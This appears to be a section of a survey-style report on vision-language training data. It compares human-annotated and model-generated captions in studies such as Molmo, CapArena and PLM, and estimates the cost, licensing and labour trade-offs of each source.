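An honest annotator can still approve a false draft answer. If the draft says that a backpack is near a car's left rear wheel, the annotator may see the backpack and approve the answer without checking which wheel it is near.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how a model's suggestions influenced 410 people labelling text. The annotators adopted so many suggestions that the overall distribution of labels changed. They were no faster than people who worked without suggestions, but they felt more confident. The tasks were subjective, so the suggestions were not necessarily wrong. People may be more independent on factual questions, such as whether a picture contains a dog.

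There is some evidence of the same effect with pictures. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* reports that annotators were more likely to choose a label for an object if the software had proposed that label. The size of the effect depended partly on how ambiguous the object looked. A statistical correction reduced the effect by up to about half, but the correction requires several judgements of each object and would be hard to apply to a long caption.

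Reviewers also let errors pass when fixing them takes work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked a model's annotations of tables about emissions. Those who had to supply a correction for every error they reported left more errors in place, but also changed fewer correct annotations. Reviewers with a less favourable view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they let fewer errors pass.

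Annotators for PixMo-AskModelAnything may accept flawed answers because accepting an answer ends the task, while rejecting it means explaining the problem and reading another version. PLM-FGQA probably has less of this problem, because its reviewers could reject a wrong answer and leave the correction to a later phase. In both designs, a reviewer can still overlook a plausible mistake, such as an answer that mentions a car when the road is empty except for a distant van.

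Having annotators answer before they see a model's output may help. In *WhoSaidIt*, annotators made their own judgement first, so the model could not influence it. The model's judgement, shown afterwards, still correctly identified several cases that people had overlooked. For image captions, an annotator could describe the picture first and then check a list of objects that a model had detected. But the annotator would still have to write the whole description, which is the work that model-written drafts are meant to save.

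## Direct comparisons of human-annotated and generated data

People and models both make false statements about images, so the way to compare their text is to train models on each kind. Few experiments change only the author of the text, because most also change the images or the task. *Vision-Flan*, for example, compared short human-labelled answers with long ones written by GPT-4. The KnowAda experiments used the same photographs for both kinds of caption, and one of the three small models they trained was much less accurate when trained on human captions than on generated ones, but human judges checked only 20 images. Molmo's development included a much larger comparison on identical images.

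### Human and GPT-4o captions for the same images

Deitke and colleagues had GPT-4o caption all 712,000 images in PixMo-Cap, which annotators had already described aloud. They trained one version of Molmo-7B-D on GPT-4o's captions and others on the human descriptions. Caption F1, explained below, scores the captions a model writes after pre-training. The benchmark average covers 11 tests, run after fine-tuning, on subjects such as charts, documents, counting and everyday photographs.

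| Images | Training captions | Caption F1 | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 712,000 from PixMo-Cap | Human, raw transcripts and cleaned captions | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| 712,000 from PixMo-Cap | Human, cleaned captions only | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| 712,000 from PixMo-Cap | Human, raw transcripts only | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| 712,000 from PixMo-Cap | GPT-4o | 52.9 | 77.5 |
| 178,000 from PixMo-Cap | Human, raw transcripts and cleaned captions | 51.6 | 76.3 |
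| 158,000 from other collections | GPT-4V and GPT-4o | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| None | None | Not measured | 74.9 |

Molmo's standard recipe, in the first row, scores 1.2 points higher than the GPT-4o version on caption F1 and 0.6 points lower on the benchmarks. But the standard recipe uses two human texts for each image, the transcript and the cleaned caption, while the GPT-4o version apparently uses one text. GPT-4o's captions score 0.1 points lower than the cleaned captions alone on caption F1 and 1.0 points higher on the benchmarks. Small differences mean little here, because doubling the number of human-captioned images from 178,000 to 356,000 lowered the benchmark average by 0.1 points.

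Human judges also compared the two versions' answers to 500 questions without knowing which model had written which. Excluding ties, they preferred the GPT-4o version 55% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real preference. If ties were about as common as in two other pairings, where they made up 50% to 60% of comparisons, only 200 to 250 comparisons would remain, with a margin of error of 6 or 7 points. Leaving out the PixMo-Cap data altogether had a clearer effect, with judges preferring that version to the standard model only 35% of the time, excluding ties.

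The GPT-4o version may also have learned something from the human captions. Molmo's fine-tuning data include 214,000 question-answer pairs that a language model wrote from those captions, and Deitke and colleagues do not mention replacing them for this version.

### Scoring captions against human speech

Caption F1 uses 1,500 test images, each with up to six spoken descriptions that annotators recorded in much the same way as the training data. GPT-4o splits a model's caption into separate statements and compares them with the transcripts:

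precision = statements consistent with the transcripts ÷ all statements in the caption

recall = transcript statements that the caption matches ÷ all statements in the transcripts

Deitke and colleagues average each measure over the images and combine the two averages into an F1 score, with the same formula as for POPE.

This method probably favours students trained on human descriptions. The transcripts determine which details earn credit, and a student trained on similar speech learns to mention the same kinds of detail. GPT-4o also checks the statements without the image, so it may reject a true detail that no annotator mentioned. However, GPT-4o might favour captions that resemble its own. Deitke and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o makes mistakes and that the transcripts are incomplete.

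The form of the training text matters too. The raw transcripts and the cleaned captions have largely the same content, but the models trained on them differ by 7.8 points in caption F1. Their benchmark scores differ by only 0.1 points.

None of these measures isolates hallucination. False statements lower a model's precision, but higher recall can offset this in the F1 score. A model with 70% precision and 44% recall has an F1 score of 54, and so does one with 60% precision and 49% recall, although 40% of the second model's statements are false, compared with 30% of the first's. The 11 benchmarks do not include a hallucination test such as POPE, and the human judges rated each answer as a whole.

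Models with similar average scores on general benchmarks can hallucinate at very different rates, as in the Tencent experiment described earlier. So although Molmo's comparison shows that the two sets of captions were about equally useful for general skills, the models trained on them could still differ in how often they hallucinate.

### The effect of the images

The 158,000 captions in the table come from ShareGPT4V and a similar GPT-4o collection. The model trained on them scored 15.3 points lower on caption F1 and 1.4 points lower on the benchmark average than the model trained on 178,000 human-captioned PixMo images. Deitke and colleagues warn that the caption scores are not directly comparable because the test images resemble PixMo-Cap. The benchmark average is a fairer comparison, and on it the model trained on generated captions did no better than the one trained without PixMo-Cap.

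GPT-4o's captions for the PixMo images produced the highest benchmark average in the table, so having a model write the text cannot fully explain why human captions did so much better in these two results. Deitke and colleagues think that PixMo-Cap has more diverse images and that GPT-4o writes better captions than GPT-4V. They did not train a model on GPT-4o captions for only 178,000 PixMo images, which would have helped separate the effect of the images from the effects of the teacher and the amount of data.

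### People's judgements of the captions themselves

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, compared captions directly instead of training models on them. They had 14 vision-language models caption photographs from DOCCI and included the dataset's long human descriptions alongside the model captions. Graduate students in language processing, including four of the authors, made 6,522 comparisons, each time seeing a photograph with two anonymous captions and deciding which was better.

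The team had first asked for scores from 1 to 5, but the judges were inconsistent because most captions covered the main content. Pairwise votes were more reliable. The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a ranking by giving each captioner a strength s, chosen so that the formula below fits the votes as closely as possible:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two equally strong captioners each win half the time, and a captioner whose strength is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time.

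GPT-4o's descriptions ranked about level with the human ones or above them. Most open models, including the large Llama-3.2-90B, ranked well below the commercial ones. InternVL2-26B was an exception, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to its unusually large image encoder. Whether generated captions are as good as human ones therefore depends heavily on the model that writes them. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and *HalDec-Bench* found that later ones make fewer false statements.

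Judges had instructions to look for precision and informativeness and to penalise invented objects heavily. In one pair, the human caption won because it correctly described a kitten leaping at a dog's face, while Qwen2-VL-72B described the kitten as standing on its hind legs and reaching for a stick. In another, GPT-4o's description of a mural as a possible deity beat Llama's "woman", which was accurate but less informative. Because each vote combines accuracy and detail, a caption with one small error can beat a correct caption that leaves a lot out, so the ranking does not measure the rate of false statements.

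Cheng and colleagues found that even expert annotators sometimes overlooked details that GPT-4o included. The models had more trouble with unusual scenes, subtle but important details, and the time on clocks. The photographs mostly show everyday scenes, so the ranking may not hold for artwork or medical images.

CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how similar an image and a text are, tended to rank the captioners in the opposite order to the judges, with a rank correlation of −0.57. GPT-4o's rankings closely matched the judges', with a correlation of 0.93.

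### The limits of generated data for video

Everyday photographs are a fairly easy subject for a strong teacher. Cho and colleagues tested generated data on a wider range of tasks, including difficult questions about video. They trained students with language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 66.1 million generated examples and 6.5 million public human-labelled ones, and tested them after every 2 million examples. They then fitted the best results at each level of computing to the formula

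error = (β × compute)^α,

where β is a constant and α shows how quickly the error falls. The last column follows from the formula, since ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^α.

| Task | α | Reduction in error with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text, charts and documents | −0.20 | 37% |
| General questions about videos | −0.15 | 29% |
| Questions about photographs | −0.11 | 22% |
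| Hard video tasks | −0.03 | 7% |

At an exponent of −0.15, halving the error takes about 100 times the compute. At −0.03 it would take about 10 billion times, so further training of this kind would barely reduce the error. The hard tasks come from seven benchmarks that test how well models understand fine details of actions, the timing of events and long videos. One of them, EventHallusion, tests whether models hallucinate events.

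Cho and colleagues conclude that scaling up generated data helps only with established, basic tasks. On documents and charts, generated data reduced errors by more than 10 points, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. The researchers suggest that reading a document is like translation, because the pixels correspond directly to text.

The plateau may be partly due to the teacher models. Cho and colleagues used only open models. Llama 3 captioned individual video frames, an early version of their own model captioned the clips, and a language model combined the results. Captions of single frames contain little information about movement. Cho and colleagues also suspect that the teachers' training data lacked the knowledge needed for the hard tasks.

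A stronger teacher might have helped with some of these tasks. GPT-4o scored 91.9% on EventHallusion, while the 8-billion-parameter student scored 77.3% even after training on human-annotated data. But on MotionBench, another of the hard benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 55.9% and the student scored 61.4%. The exponents also combine the effects of model size and training length, so they do not isolate the value of the data.

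### Adding human-annotated video data

To fill the gap, Cho and colleagues collected PLM-FGQA and PLM-STC, the human-annotated question-answer pairs and captions described in the previous section. To measure their effect, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter student model on about 4 million other examples, with and without the new data.

| Data added | Overall average | Fine-grained video questions | Video hallucination tests |
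|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 42.2 | 64.9 |
| Generated | 54.3 | 48.8 | 73.3 |
| Generated and PLM-STC | 57.9 | 48.6 | 74.2 |
| Generated and PLM-FGQA | 56.7 | 50.1 | 76.3 |
| Generated and both human-annotated sets | 61.2 | 50.2 | 76.3 |

The human-annotated data raised the overall average by 6.9 points even though it had less than a twentieth as many examples as the generated data, which raised it by 5.8. But three of the 11 scores in that average come from PLM-VideoBench, the team's own benchmark, which was built largely through the same annotation effort as the human-annotated training data. Those three scores account for about two thirds of the 6.9-point gain. On the other eight, which come from outside benchmarks, the generated data raised the average by 5.5 points, from 56.6 to 62.1, and adding the human-annotated data raised it by another 3.3, to 65.4.

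On the hallucination tests, generated data raised the score by 8.4 points. Adding human-annotated data raised it by another 3.0, and PLM-FGQA produced that entire gain without PLM-STC. Generated data can therefore make a student model more resistant to hallucination, at least on tests in which it chooses between given answers. These tests do not measure the accuracy of its captions.

Cho and colleagues did not train a student model on model-written answers to the same questions, so the human-annotated data may have helped partly because it covered new kinds of question, such as which way a hand moves, and not only because people had supplied or checked the answers. Molmo's comparison avoids this problem because only the source of the captions changed.

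### Mixing model-written details into human captions

The captions for Molmo2 combine human narration with the original Molmo's descriptions of individual frames. To test this mixture, Clark and colleagues trained two 4-billion-parameter models, one on the human narration alone and one on the merged captions. They scored the models' captions against at least four human captions per video, using a method similar to Molmo's caption F1.

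| Training captions | Precision | Recall | Caption F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human narration only | 66.7% | 13.3% | 22.1 |
| Merged with Molmo's frame descriptions | 59.5% | 25.4% | 35.5 |

The frame descriptions nearly doubled recall, but the share of statements that failed the precision check rose from 33.3% to 40.5%. The merged captions are clearly better by F1, though a developer who mainly wants to avoid false statements might still prefer the human narration.

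The real loss of accuracy may be smaller than these figures suggest, because some of the rejected statements may be true. The frame descriptions add small visual details that human annotators are likely to leave out. Clark and colleagues do not report results for a student trained only on model-written captions, so the comparison is incomplete.

Strong closed models might be good teachers for this task. GPT-5 mini scored 56.6 on the same caption test, compared with 43.2 for the finished Molmo2-8B, even though the test's references are human captions.

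Clark and colleagues also compared two sources of training data for pointing at objects and counting them in videos: points that annotators clicked and points that a program derived from existing tracking labels. On a counting test made from tracking labels, the model trained on the annotators' points scored 60.0% and the one trained on the program's points scored 61.6%. On a test that the team collected in the same way as its human-annotated data, the scores were 34.3% and 9.0%, respectively. As with PLM-VideoBench, the human data helped most on a test that resembled it, but the human-annotated set was also more than ten times as large as the other.

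### Endoscopy images

Teacher models may be much less accurate in specialist fields. In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had GPT-4o write reports on 1,816 endoscopy images. They prompted it to cover 12 diagnostic questions, such as whether the image shows bleeding and how many polyps there are. Four experts then checked every sentence and corrected the errors.

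Of GPT-4o's reports, 30.4% were entirely correct, 67.8% mixed correct and false sentences, and 1.7% had an error in every sentence. Accuracy was higher for individual facts. On the test images, 86.0% of the answers to diagnostic questions in the reports were correct. With 12 independent answers at that accuracy, only 16% of reports would be free of errors, so the mistakes were probably concentrated in certain reports.

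Khanal and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on the corrected reports. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on the diagnostic questions rose from 50.9% to 83.1%, and the other three reached similar accuracy. None outperformed GPT-4o, but the comparison favours GPT-4o because the reference answers come from corrected versions of its reports.

Training the same models to mark and rewrite the false sentences in GPT-4o's reports worked better, raising accuracy to between 88.4% and 90.9%. These models' reports were about as close in wording to the references as GPT-4o's were, which suggests that the models were also editing GPT-4o's reports during the test. If so, their scores measure how well they correct a draft, and are not directly comparable with those of models that write a report from the image alone.

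Khanal and colleagues did not train any model on the uncorrected reports, so their experiment cannot show how much the experts' corrections improved the student models. It does show that a teacher model able to match people on everyday photographs can make errors in most of its reports on medical images. GPT-4o is an older model, and current teachers may do better.

### Distillation and scientific transparency

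Cho and colleagues argue that distillation from closed models hides where a student model's ability comes from, whether or not the generated text is accurate. A student may do well on a benchmark because of its own design or training method, or because its teacher trained on the benchmark or on private data collected to resemble it. Outsiders cannot check what the teacher was trained on. Distillation can also conceal gaps in public data, because the teacher fills them with knowledge from unknown sources.

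Deitke and colleagues make a similar argument. They accept that distillation may work well, but say that researchers also need to know how to build a competitive model without it.

Researchers disagree about which teacher models count as proprietary. Cho and colleagues describe their data as free of proprietary models because their teachers were openly available. Clark and colleagues consider Llama 3 proprietary and criticise Cho and colleagues' data for using it. Anyone can download Llama 3's weights, but its training data are not public, so researchers cannot trace everything a student model learned from it.

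Training on human-annotated captions does not make a model fully traceable either. Two of the four main versions of Molmo use a language model with undisclosed training data, and all four use OpenAI's CLIP encoder, whose training data are also closed. Deitke and colleagues tested a fully open encoder, MetaCLIP, and found that it worked about as well.

The transparency argument concerns scientific knowledge and does not show that distilled models are less reliable. A student model can learn accurate descriptions from a teacher model whose training is secret, and Molmo did about as well with GPT-4o's captions as with human ones. But secrecy can make reliability harder to measure. If a teacher has trained on a hallucination benchmark and passes on what it learned, its student may do well on that benchmark but still hallucinate on new images.

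## What each kind of data costs

Human and GPT-4o captions were about equally useful for training Molmo, but a dense caption costs roughly 50 cents to several dollars if a person produces it and a few cents at most if a commercial model does. Rule-based text costs almost nothing once someone has written the programs and labelled the images.

### Time and pay for human captions

In *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* (2019), annotators described each image aloud while pointing with a mouse, then typed out their own recording. This took 144.7 seconds per image, including 104.3 seconds of typing, for captions averaging 36.5 words. The team discarded 23.5% of the annotations, mostly because of bad transcriptions, so each usable caption took about 189 seconds of work. Deitke and colleagues later used speech recognition instead of typing.

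Long written descriptions take much more time. Garg and colleagues report that one ImageInWords annotator took about 800 seconds for 170 words, even with a model's draft to start from. If the 30% time saving from having annotators work in sequence applies to all three annotators' combined time, a finished description took about 28 minutes.

*Chain-of-Talkers (CoTalk)* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared spoken and typed annotation, though with only eight participants. Speakers produced 0.40 object-attribute pairs (such as "red bicycle") per second and typists 0.17. In a comparison of two ways to organize spoken annotation, the rate was 0.42 when each annotator added only what earlier ones had missed, and 0.30 when annotators worked separately and repeated each other. These rates imply 87 seconds per image instead of 112, a 22% reduction, although the paper reports 48%.

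Recent projects that report wages paid about $10 an hour. *CapRiCorn-1K* (2026) paid that rate for labelling videos, and *DiaDem* (2026) paid it for correcting video descriptions drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AVSCap* (2026) paid graduate students $12 an hour to caption video clips. *GAVEL* (2026) instead paid about $0.30 for each image-caption pair. Its annotators decided whether the caption was wrong and, if so, explained the error and drew a box around the relevant part of the image.

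| Task | Time per item | Pay | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe an image aloud and type it out (Localized Narratives) | 2.4 minutes | $10 an hour (assumed) | $0.40 |
| Expand a draft to 170 words (Garg and colleagues) | 13 minutes | $10 an hour (assumed) | $2.22 |
| Caption a video clip (*AVSCap*) | 20 minutes | $12 an hour | $4.00 |
| Check a caption (*GAVEL*) | Not stated | $0.30 per pair | $0.30 |

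Even fast methods take many hours at the scale of PixMo-Cap. Describing 712,000 images for 90 seconds each would take 17,800 hours of speech, about nine years of full-time work for one person. At $10 an hour, that would cost $178,000 before any review. The project's actual total differs from this illustration because the team began with three annotators per image and collected 1.3 million recordings. At the 60-second minimum, those recordings alone would come to about 21,700 hours.

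### The price of a generated caption

Commercial providers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*, a 2025 price list, counts a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image as 1,290 tokens and four characters of text as about one token. Other models count images differently, but these figures are good enough for an estimate. A 210-token prompt brings the input to 1,500 tokens per image, and a 200-word caption is about 300 tokens of output.

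In late 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. A caption therefore costs

1,500 × $10 ÷ 1,000,000 + 300 × $50 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.03.

Batch processing, which suits work that can wait, halves this to $0.015, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Google offers the same discount.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 100,000 captions | With batch discount |
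|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $600 | $300 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 / $3.75 | $225 | $113 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $30 | $15 |

The Gemini price comes from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

These estimates assume the model answers immediately. If it first writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, billed as output, the batch price of an Astra caption rises from $0.015 to $0.04. The cheapest model may make more mistakes, so these prices do not show which model is the best value.

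### A budget for 100,000 dense captions

The following budget is for a developer who already has the images and wants captions of about 200 words. It is based on rates of $10 an hour for annotators, $60 an hour for engineers and $3 an hour for a rented graphics processor (GPU). It excludes recruitment, management and any review of the finished text.

| Source | Further assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
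| People speaking | 3 minutes per image, including time to look at it; $1,000 for transcription and clean-up | $51,000 |
| People expanding drafts in writing | 800 seconds per image, one annotator each | $222,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Batch price; 20 hours of engineering | $2,700 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Batch price; 20 hours of engineering | $1,500 |
| Open model on a rented GPU | 1,000 output tokens per second; 40 hours of engineering | $2,425 |
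| Programs using existing labels | 38 programs, 8 hours of engineering each | $18,000 |
| Programs using new human-drawn boxes | The same programs, plus 408 seconds of labelling per image | $132,000 |

For the open model, computing accounts for only $25 of the total. At the assumed speed, one GPU would generate all 30 million tokens in 8.3 hours. At a tenth of that speed, computing would still cost only $250. The open model's cost advantage appears at larger scales. Ten million captions would cost about $5,000 with it, $31,000 with Sol and $151,000 with Astra.

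The cost of using programs depends mostly on whether suitable labels already exist. The estimate of 38 programs matches the number in ProVision, but the eight hours for each is a guess, and a coding agent could reduce it considerably. With existing labels, further examples are nearly free, but if people have to draw boxes, the labelling costs far more than the programming. *Connecting Vision and Language with Localized Narratives* cites an earlier project in which drawing boxes for an average of 8.7 objects took 408 seconds per image. Those boxes would not include the attributes and relations that a dense caption needs, and the resulting captions would still read like a list.

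The human budgets depend most on wages. At $20 an hour, the spoken captions would cost $101,000, about 37 times as much as Astra's.

### Cost per correct caption

A low price is less attractive if much of the text is wrong. A simple adjustment is

cost per correct example = price per example ÷ share of examples that are correct.

In *HalDec-Bench*, 6.5% of the sentences in GPT-5's captions were false. If a caption has eight sentences and errors are independent, 58% of captions (0.935⁸) contain no false sentence. At $0.015 per caption, each correct caption then costs $0.026. Spoken human captions cost at least $0.50 each, even if all of them are correct, so generated captions would be cheaper per correct caption as long as more than 3% of them were correct.

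The formula has a practical weakness: the developer doesn't know which captions are correct. Finding out requires checking, which for a strong teacher costs much more than generation. If people check every caption and discard the faulty ones, the formula becomes

cost per correct example = (price per example + price of checking) ÷ share of examples that are correct.

With GAVEL's $0.30 as the price of checking, a correct generated caption costs ($0.015 + $0.30) ÷ 0.58, or $0.54. This is slightly more than the $0.50 for an unchecked spoken caption. Generated captions would be cheaper only if more than 63% were correct.

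But people make mistakes too. In a check of 100 Localized Narratives captions, 98.0% of the nouns and verbs were accurate. The captions averaged about 16 such words, so if errors were independent, about 73% of captions would have all of them right. If 80% of the longer spoken captions are correct and they get the same $0.30 check, each correct one costs ($0.50 + $0.30) ÷ 0.8, or $1.00. Generated captions are then cheaper if more than about 32% of them are correct.

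Correcting faulty drafts is often better than discarding them. The cost per finished caption is then

price of draft + price of checking + share of drafts with errors × price of a correction.

If a correction costs $0.20, which pays for 72 seconds of work, a checked caption costs $0.015 + $0.30 + 0.42 × $0.20, or $0.40, in total. That is about 20% less than a new spoken caption and 82% less than a written one, which costs $2.22. Checking therefore saves little when people can describe the picture aloud instead of writing.

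The saving disappears if checking or correcting takes much longer than assumed. At $10 an hour, $0.30 pays for 108 seconds. Participants in Shen and colleagues' study needed 55 seconds just to read an earlier annotation, which leaves less than a minute to compare the text with the image. Garg and colleagues warn that annotators given poor drafts spend longer finding the useful parts than they would producing the information themselves.

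Automatic checking is much cheaper. Checking 100,000 captions with GPT-6 Sol costs about $205 at the batch price, assuming 1,800 input tokens per caption (for the image, caption and instructions) and 50 output tokens. But automatic checkers miss many of the errors in captions from strong models, as described earlier, so they can't replace human checking where accuracy matters.

### The cost of errors that remain

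Cost per correct example treats a wrong caption as wasted money, although a student model also learns from it. A fuller estimate adds the harm:

full cost = price + checking + share of examples still wrong × harm per wrong example.

Suppose nobody checks the captions, and 42% of the generated ones and 20% of the human ones contain an error. A human caption is then worth the extra $0.485 if a faulty caption does more than about $2.20 of harm ($0.485 ÷ (0.42 − 0.20)).

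No one has measured that harm in dollars, and it likely varies from error to error. Consistent mistakes probably do more damage than scattered ones, and an error that is harmless in a holiday photo caption could be dangerous in a medical report. The share of correct captions therefore matters less than which errors remain and how people will use the model.

The formula also counts a caption with one wrong colour as a complete failure, adds nothing for detail, and does not account for whether an accurate caption is too detailed for a small student model.

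### Licence terms and dependence on a provider

Besides its price, generated data can carry legal restrictions. Zhang and colleagues, who built ProVision, note that licence terms can prevent developers from training on a model's output. Reuters (November 2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, reports that distillation (training one model on another's output) is common and not illegal in itself, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use for building competing models. A company that sells a general-purpose model is therefore more likely to breach such terms than a hospital that trains a narrow tool for its own use, though this depends on their exact wording.

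These limits are now part of a dispute between governments. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that three US security agencies accused the firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters.

Zhang and colleagues argue that rule-based data avoids the licensing problem because scene graphs and programs need not involve a proprietary model. This is true of their human-made graphs, but their automatic graphs rely partly on a version of LLaVA-1.5, whose training data include text by GPT-4. A cautious developer would still have to check whether any terms apply to such indirect use. Human-annotated data can also have restrictions. For example, Urbanek and colleagues released DCI under a licence that forbids commercial use.

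A provider can also change its prices or withdraw a model. The Gemini 3.8 Flash price used above is listed by Google Cloud as an introductory offer and will double after December 31, 2026. The increase adds $225 to the standard price of 100,000 captions and $225,000 to that of 100 million. If the provider withdraws the model, the developer keeps the finished captions but can't extend the dataset with the same teacher. Downloading an open model avoids this risk.

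### Delay and working conditions

Human annotation takes time to organise. Urbanek and colleagues collected DCI's 7,805 images from spring to autumn 2023 with about 80 regular workers. Before admitting workers to the full task, they spent a month on a first qualifying round and reviewed about 600 trial annotations by hand. Garg and colleagues trained their annotators for a month.

More annotators can finish the work sooner. Localized Narratives used 156 full-time annotators for about 849,000 images. At 189 seconds per usable caption, that is roughly seven weeks of work for each annotator. Under the budget assumptions above, 100,000 spoken captions would take 5,000 hours. That is five weeks for 50 people working 20 hours a week, while an open model could produce the same number of captions overnight.

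How annotators are paid can affect the data as well as their working conditions. Paying per item rewards speed, so *CapRiCorn-1K* and *DiaDem* paid by the hour. Urbanek and colleagues gave bonuses to workers who missed the target pace but did exceptional work. In DenseAnnotate, Lin and colleagues stopped recordings after three minutes to limit fatigue. These measures cost money, but cutting them may encourage annotators to rush or paste in chatbot text.

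Whether $10 an hour is fair depends on where the annotators live. *DiaDem*, whose annotators were based in Asia, calls the rate highly competitive, but it would be low in many richer countries. A developer that budgets for the lowest available wage may therefore rely on conditions it would not accept for its own staff.

### Dividing a budget

The following splits are inferences from these prices and the earlier experiments. No study has tested them.

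A small project working with everyday photographs could spend most of its money on checking. With $5,000, it could spend $1,500 on generating 100,000 captions with GPT-6 Sol, including engineering, $500 on 1,000 spoken human captions to test the student against, and $3,000 on 10,000 human checks. The first 400 checks should cover a random sample, which would cost $120 and estimate the share of correct captions to within about 5 percentage points. The remaining checks could go to the kinds of scene where the sample shows repeated errors. If the project also needs instruction data, the *Vision-Flan* result suggests that 1,000 generated records can be enough to teach the style of the answers.

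For a large project, the price of generation and the gaps in the teacher's abilities matter more. With $500,000, a developer could spend about $150,000 on ten million captions from a strong commercial model, if its terms allow this, and $50,000 on programs for charts, clocks and counting. Another $200,000 could go to human annotation of material that the teacher handles badly, such as fine movements in video, and $100,000 to checking. An open teacher would save most of the $150,000, but its captions might need more correction.

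In a high-stakes field such as medicine, nearly all the money should go to experts. Most of GPT-4o's endoscopy reports contained errors, and reports from a newer teacher model would still need checking. Generating 10,000 reports costs a few hundred dollars, but reviewing them costs $100,000 if an expert charges $100 an hour and takes six minutes to check and correct each one. Experts should also write some reports without seeing a draft, because a draft can influence their judgement. The developer should keep those reports for testing.
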